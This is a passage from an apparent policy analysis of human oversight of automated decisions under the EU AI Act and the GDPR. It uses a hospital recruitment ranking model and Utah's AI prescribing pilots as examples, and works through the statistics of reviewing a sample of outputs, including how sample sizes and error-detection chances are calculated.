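The usual remedy is to plant known errors in the normal queue, mixed with odd but correct scores so that recruiters do not learn to reject anything unusual. This reliably measures attention, but it is less certain how much it improves detection in everyday work with AI. It also gives reviewers feedback, which professionals in the Commission's study said they lacked, though feedback does not guarantee that they will catch more errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor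 recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

**Time pressure.** *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little time among the things that stop people noticing signs of a problem. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the same point to the Financial Times in 2025, saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). None of these experiments tested the obvious remedy, a smaller workload, by varying the time available and measuring the effect on errors. In the treatment trial, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions but took longer, which hints that good review takes time. A hospital that counts on the tool to halve its recruiters' hours may leave them too little time for useful review. It could check by giving recruiters the same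 test batch with different time limits.

A recruiter who sees only a model's half-page summary cannot know what the model left out. Even when the original is available, people defer more to the model as checking becomes harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Developers often respond by adding explanations of the software's output. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In the dermatology study, citations helped physicians accept correct answers but also made wrong answers more persuasive.

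Showing the recruiter what the model did not use, such as unread lines of a CV, is probably better than showing a generated justification for the score. But no display of a single case would have exposed the error at the packaging site, because the reviewers there needed results from the other sites.

**Reviewers lacked real authority to disagree.** After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants and discussed the task with them in small groups. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the employer's interests, they put the employer first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

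The researchers recommend such guidance and regular checks on the AI's recommendations and people's reasons for overriding them. Their experiment did not test either measure, so the effect is unknown. Guidance could also backfire if it only lists permitted reasons, because a recruiter who senses that something is wrong may not find her reason on the list. A hospital can at least check whether recruiters' authority to depart from the ranking exists only on paper by asking what happened to the last few who did so.

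### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a questionable tool because a person will check it, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

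In the hospital example, managers would buy the ranking model despite doubts about how it treats foreign-trained nurses, because recruiters would make the final decision. The recruiters, who have three minutes for each application, would follow the scores. If a rejected nurse complained, the hospital would reply that a recruiter had made the decision. Without the promise of oversight, the managers might have asked harder questions before buying the model.

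Green would shift the main safeguard from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then need a chance to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

In its 2025 briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor says that human presence on its own is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

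Human oversight sometimes works, and the law can require proof that it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges most of the criticisms of oversight but also cites cases in which operators identified errors by automated systems. The Parliament Magazine's article cites child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice, and argues for mandatory tests of human oversight. If a hospital's recruiters catch most of the planted errors in a test at their normal workload, the hospital has a reason to rely on them. If they don't, it has to change the review arrangement or stop using the tool.

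The AI Act also differs from many of the policies Green criticises because adding a reviewer does not exempt a provider from the other requirements or remove its system from the high-risk category.

This addresses Green's concerns only in part. Providers choose their own tests, so a provider could check only that the override button works and still use the recruiter's presence to reassure buyers. The fundamental rights impact assessment doesn't require a public hospital to show beforehand that its recruiters can catch errors, and the Act has no equivalent to Green's proposal for public approval of the tool's use.

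## Whether checking a sample of outputs is enough

Suppose a group of hospitals receives 10,000 job applications a month and lets the recruitment product decide by itself who goes forward. Recruiters check 300 of those decisions at the end of the month, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. Reading every application would take 500 hours. Output sampling is attractive because it saves so much time, but the law does not clearly allow it as the only form of oversight, and a sample can miss a whole group of wrongly rejected applicants.

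### The argument under Article 14

Article 14 does not expressly require a person to review every output of every high-risk system. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate, so some systems can have less of it than others (European Commission, *Article 14*). Lawmakers did require a check of each case for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm every match. A deployer could infer that they left open whether to check each case for other systems.

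The two-person rule in paragraph 5 shows that most systems don't need two reviewers for each output, but it doesn't show that they need none. Paragraph 5 introduces the rule with the words "in addition", and recital 73, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls it an "enhanced human oversight requirement" because a wrong match can have significant consequences. Lawmakers may have been adding a second reviewer where they already expected one.

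The main textual objection to sampling comes from paragraph 4(d), under which an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". That includes the case of an applicant outside the sample, whose file nobody opens. A supporter of sampling can reply that paragraph 4 requires overseers to have this ability, and only "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't require them to use it every time. This reply works if recruiters can open any application and still change the result, but not if rejections go out overnight and the hospital fills the post before anyone looks.

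Timing also matters under paragraph 2, which requires oversight to aim to "prevent or minimise" risks. A check at the end of the month cannot prevent a rejection sent on the third. It may still minimise the harm if the job is still open, or if the same fault would otherwise have continued for a year. A check a month later neither prevents nor minimises the harm to a patient who has received the wrong dose of insulin.

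The monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 are also a reason not to rely on sampling alone for human oversight under Article 14. Those articles already require deployers and providers to monitor high-risk systems, so Article 14 would add little if a monthly sample satisfied it too. Sampling can still be part of oversight, because Article 14(4)(a) expects overseers to monitor the system's operation, and one sample can serve several duties.

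As of early December 2026, no court, authority, final guideline or harmonised standard appears to have settled whether checking a sample of outputs is enough. Courts have had little opportunity to rule because the duties don't apply yet, and DIN still lists the oversight standard as a draft.

The nearest thing to an official answer is non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor. AESIA (2025) says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend waiting until afterwards for a person to intervene, because the effect on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its two worked examples, a doctor confirms every insulin dose and an official validates every payment to a family in need. "Usually" leaves room for exceptions, and AESIA accepts that a person often cannot intervene in every action. A deployer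 in Spain that relied only on sampling should still expect to justify it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The hospitals must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

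Article 22 allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, so a deployer should check the current text.

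In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could face a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

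Under this reasoning, a recruiter's clicking "approve" does not necessarily make the decision a human one. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the hospitals' recruiters follow the ranking model as consistently, an applicant could argue that the model's score determined the outcome.

The SCHUFA ruling does not mention sampling, but Article 22 of the GDPR protects each person against solely automated decisions about them. A recruiter who reads 300 of 10,000 applications does not seem to take part in deciding the other 9,700, so those decisions probably count as solely automated. If recruiters check the sample only after the rejections have gone out, the decisions on those 300 probably do too.

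Regulators' guidance supports this reading. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is more specific about timing in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance applies the UK's own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025, so it has no authority in the EU. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires the reviewer to look at a decision before it applies to the person, while it can still be changed. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient. A planned random sample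 also leaves some decisions unchecked, although the hospitals could argue that it is not ad hoc.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, which organisations often confuse. Involvement means a person's part in making the decision, while intervention means a review that someone can request after an automated decision. An appeal form is therefore a safeguard, but it doesn't make the original decision human. Choosing the criteria in advance doesn't either. In its work on recruitment, the ICO considers that human input at the design phase is not enough by itself, because it comes long before any decision about a particular applicant.

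Human review may not be enough even for the decisions in the sample. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, described earlier ICO advice that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed its outputs.

A solely automated decision can be lawful. According to the 2018 EU guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a popular job may need automated sifting to produce a shortlist. The hospitals might rely on that reasoning for a large seasonal recruitment drive, if rejected applicants can have a person reconsider their case. They would struggle to justify it for a post with 12 applicants. Complying with Article 22 would not prove that they comply with Article 14, which requires oversight whether or not anyone appeals.

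### What a random sample can find

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 decisions, or 1 percent, are wrong. A random sample of 300 has roughly a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing all the errors, and so about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

Reviewers do not recognise every error they see. If they spot 70 percent, each sampled decision has a 0.7 percent chance of revealing an error. The calculation then uses 0.993 instead of 0.99, and the chance of catching at least one error falls to 88 percent.

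Checking a sample may be enough to discover that the system makes mistakes, but it does little for the people affected. On average, the sample contains three of the 100 wrong decisions, and reviewers catch two. The other 98 stand unless the hospitals use the two caught errors to find the rest.

If recruiters reviewed all 10,000 decisions with the same 70 percent hit rate, they would catch 70 errors and miss 30. They might become tired and careless over 500 hours of work, but their hit rate would have to fall to about 2 percent before full review caught as few errors as the sample. Sampling takes far less time, but it doesn't protect individual applicants nearly as well.

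Managers can also read too much into a sample in which nobody finds an error. If reviewers recognised every error, managers could be 95 percent confident after 300 clean results that the error rate was below about 1 percent. If reviewers recognised only 70 percent of errors, that limit would rise to about 1.4 percent. As many as 140 of the 10,000 decisions could then be wrong, and recruiters would still report to management that they had found no errors.

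### When one group has all the errors

AI systems often make mistakes in clusters. Suppose the parser mishandles one country's nursing certificates. The product wrongly rejects 20 of the 200 applicants who hold them and makes no other errors. The overall error rate is only 0.2 percent, but one in ten applicants with those certificates loses a fair chance of a job.

A random sample of 300 will contain about six people from the group. It has only a 46 percent chance of including one of the 20 errors, and a 35 percent chance that a reviewer with a 70 percent hit rate catches one. Deliberately choosing more files from the group changes the result without adding to the work:

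| Files from the group of 200 | Files from the other 9,800 | Chance of including an error | Chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6, by chance | About 294 | 46% | 35% |
| Exactly 6 | 294 | 47% | 36% |
| 30 | 270 | 97% | 90% |
| 60 | 240 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Dividing the sample into groups, which statisticians call stratification, barely helps if each group's share of the sample matches its share of the applicants, so small groups have to be over-represented. This only slightly reduces the chance of finding errors among the other applicants. If 1 percent of their 9,800 decisions were wrong, a sample of 270 would still have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one wrong decision.

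Repeating a simple random sample every month would probably find the fault eventually. The chance of catching at least one error rises to 72 percent after three months and 92 percent after six. But by then the product would have wrongly rejected 120 people, and most of the posts would be filled.

Sampling by group works only if someone thinks of the right group. In the case Pharmaceutical Online describes, a pharmaceutical company's tool never rated a problem at its packaging site as high risk. The company could have found the error by comparing sites, but might have missed it by sampling by date or type of problem. The hospitals therefore need a random sample of all decisions to catch problems nobody foresaw, plus larger samples from groups where they have reason to expect trouble.

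### Which outputs to review before they take effect

A person should review an output before it takes effect if a mistake would be serious and difficult to undo, or if the law requires it. Rejections are the clearest case in recruitment, because a recruiter can correct a wrong invitation at the interview but never meets an applicant who was wrongly rejected. Checking a sample afterwards is easier to defend when a mistake does little harm, for example if the model only sets the order in which recruiters read applications and they read them all.

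If the hospitals have a valid reason to automate some rejections, recruiters should still read the riskiest ones first. These include rejections where the parser could not fully read the file, where the provider's instructions say the model handles the applicant's qualifications badly, or where the score is close to the cut-off. This selection will miss mistakes that the system made with high confidence, so the sample must also include rejections that the system treated as straightforward.

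The hospitals can also hold back the whole batch until recruiters have checked the sample. If the recruiters find a serious fault, no rejections go out. A delay of a few days would prevent much of the harm from a widespread error, which an end-of-month check cannot do. The delay would not help an applicant whose individual error fell outside the sample, and her rejection would probably still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

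### Choosing the sample

For a large batch, the hospitals can calculate the number of files to review as follows:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p × h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, C is the desired chance of catching at least one error, p is the lowest error rate the check should detect, and h is the share of errors that reviewers catch in the files they check. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error when 1 percent of files contain errors and reviewers catch 70 percent of those they see, the sample must contain 427 files. The often-quoted figure of about 300 assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample.

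The hospitals need to review 42 files from the group with foreign certificates to detect a 10 percent error rate in that group, and 85 to detect a 5 percent rate. The formula slightly overstates the number for small groups, so the hospitals would review slightly more files than necessary. Reviewing 427 files from the whole batch and 42 from the group would take about 23 hours a month.

Ten groups at 42 files each would need 420 reviews on top of the general sample, so the hospitals have to choose which groups to check. Good candidates are groups that the provider tested least, groups with unusual documents, and groups whose rejection rate has recently changed. The records often already include country of qualification, file format, type of post and hospital. Grouping applicants by ethnicity or health would need a separate justification, because the GDPR restricts the use of such data.

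A computer should draw the sample at random within each group. If a recruiter picks the files, or reviews the first 300 of the month, the probabilities above no longer apply. The hospitals should draw most of the files from rejections and spread them over the month, since an update on the 20th may introduce a fault that is absent from earlier files.

The hit rate should be based on a test rather than a guess. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes for reviewers to find, but only in a test environment, because a planted mistake in a live system could cause a real one. Planting errors in the normal queue is common but conflicts with this advice. If the hospitals do it, they need a reliable way to remove each planted error before it affects an applicant.

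### When to widen the review or stop the system

The hospitals should decide before they draw the sample what each result will lead to. Otherwise managers may explain away an inconvenient one. If the provider's accuracy figures imply a 1 percent error rate, reviewers with a 70 percent hit rate should find about three errors in 427 files. They would find seven or more only about 3 percent of the time, so seven is a reasonable trigger for a full review:

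| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to six unrelated errors in the general sample | Correct them, look for causes and continue |
| Seven or more errors | Review every rejection since the last satisfactory sample |
| One error in a group that the hospitals sampled separately | Review the whole group |
| Two errors with the same cause | Find and review every case with that cause |
| A serious fault whose extent nobody can establish | Stop automated decisions and return applications to the queue |

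The cause of each error matters as well as the number of errors. One rejection caused by a deleted nursing degree may matter more than six slightly low scores, because it suggests that the parser has deleted others. Reading the other 158 files with foreign certificates would take about eight hours, a modest amount of work for finding most of the people affected.

When errors are rare, most of the recruiters' objections will be false alarms, even if the recruiters are good reviewers. A second recruiter should therefore examine each objection before it counts towards a trigger, ideally without knowing what the first one concluded.

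The hospitals should restart the model only after someone has found the cause, corrected it and tested the correction on old and new files. An error-free sample from the following week would not be enough if it contained no foreign certificates.

### Correcting similar cases and keeping records

When recruiters confirm an error, they should find out what caused it before they correct the individual case. If they learn, for example, that the parser drops a degree whenever a certificate has two columns, the hospitals can search for every two-column certificate since the update that introduced the fault, reread those applications, and contact anyone whose result should have been different. An applicant can rejoin the process if the post is still open. Otherwise, the hospitals can at least tell her what happened and consider her for the next vacancy.

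They should also tell the recruitment company, because its other customers may have the same problem. The company can often trace a fault further than they can, since it knows which versions of the parser and ranking model each customer used.

This search is possible only if the records contain enough detail. For each sampling round, the hospitals should keep:

- the period covered, the number of decisions in it and the versions of the components
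- how they divided the decisions into groups and drew the sample
- the system's proposed result and the reviewer's final one, both of which AESIA recommends recording
- who reviewed each file, when, for how long and with what reasons
- the confirmed errors, their causes, and the search for similar cases
- what the hospitals corrected, whom they contacted, and who decided to continue or stop

A report of the errors found should also state how many decisions nobody reviewed. A manager who reads only "three errors in 427 files" may think the problem is small, but will probably ask more questions on learning that 9,573 applicants were outside the general sample.

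### Staged review in Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot in the US state of Utah shows how a regulator can make lighter review depend on results. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state authorised an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne.

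For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that they do this weekly, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on a company blog post, describes a sample of 10 percent each month. The company says a physician will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation.

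To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Its contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires it to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, which neither side can change without a signed amendment. Nolla also cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

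Utah has stricter numerical thresholds for Legion, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests in advance, with more than 98 percent agreement. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with more than 99 percent agreement, and then check random samples each month. Throughout, the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

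These thresholds are better than a vague promise to reduce oversight once the system has proved reliable, but the small samples limit what meeting them can show. If Nolla's AI agreed with physicians only 92 percent of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement in the first 100 cases. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, because a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it.

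The third stage has the same weakness as the hospitals' monthly check. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a 10 percent sample would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it will not reveal a patient who receives acne cream for a different skin condition and stops using the app.

The consumer group Public Citizen criticised this approach before the acne pilot began. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholarship for the claim that staged designs create a path to "episodic rather than continuous" human review. The description is fair. Episodic review may be acceptable when the condition is mild, the list of creams is short and the patient can message a physician at any time, but it would be much harder to defend for insulin.

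The hospitals could adopt the idea of reducing review once a model has performed well, and add two conditions. Each new version of the ranking model would return to full review, and someone outside the recruitment team would have to approve any reduction. The AI Act does not require a public authority to approve it. Passing a threshold would not change the position under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a good record with earlier applicants does not mean that a person is involved in rejecting the next one.

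Utah's acne pilot can't yet show how well sampling works. It began on 5 October 2026, and its first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so physicians cannot move to sampling, the third stage, before late December. The company must send the state monthly reports. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, these cover matters such as the number of patients and any outcomes observed. The reports would be more useful for judging the third stage if they also gave the number of prescriptions no physician had reviewed and the share of known errors that physicians caught in a test.
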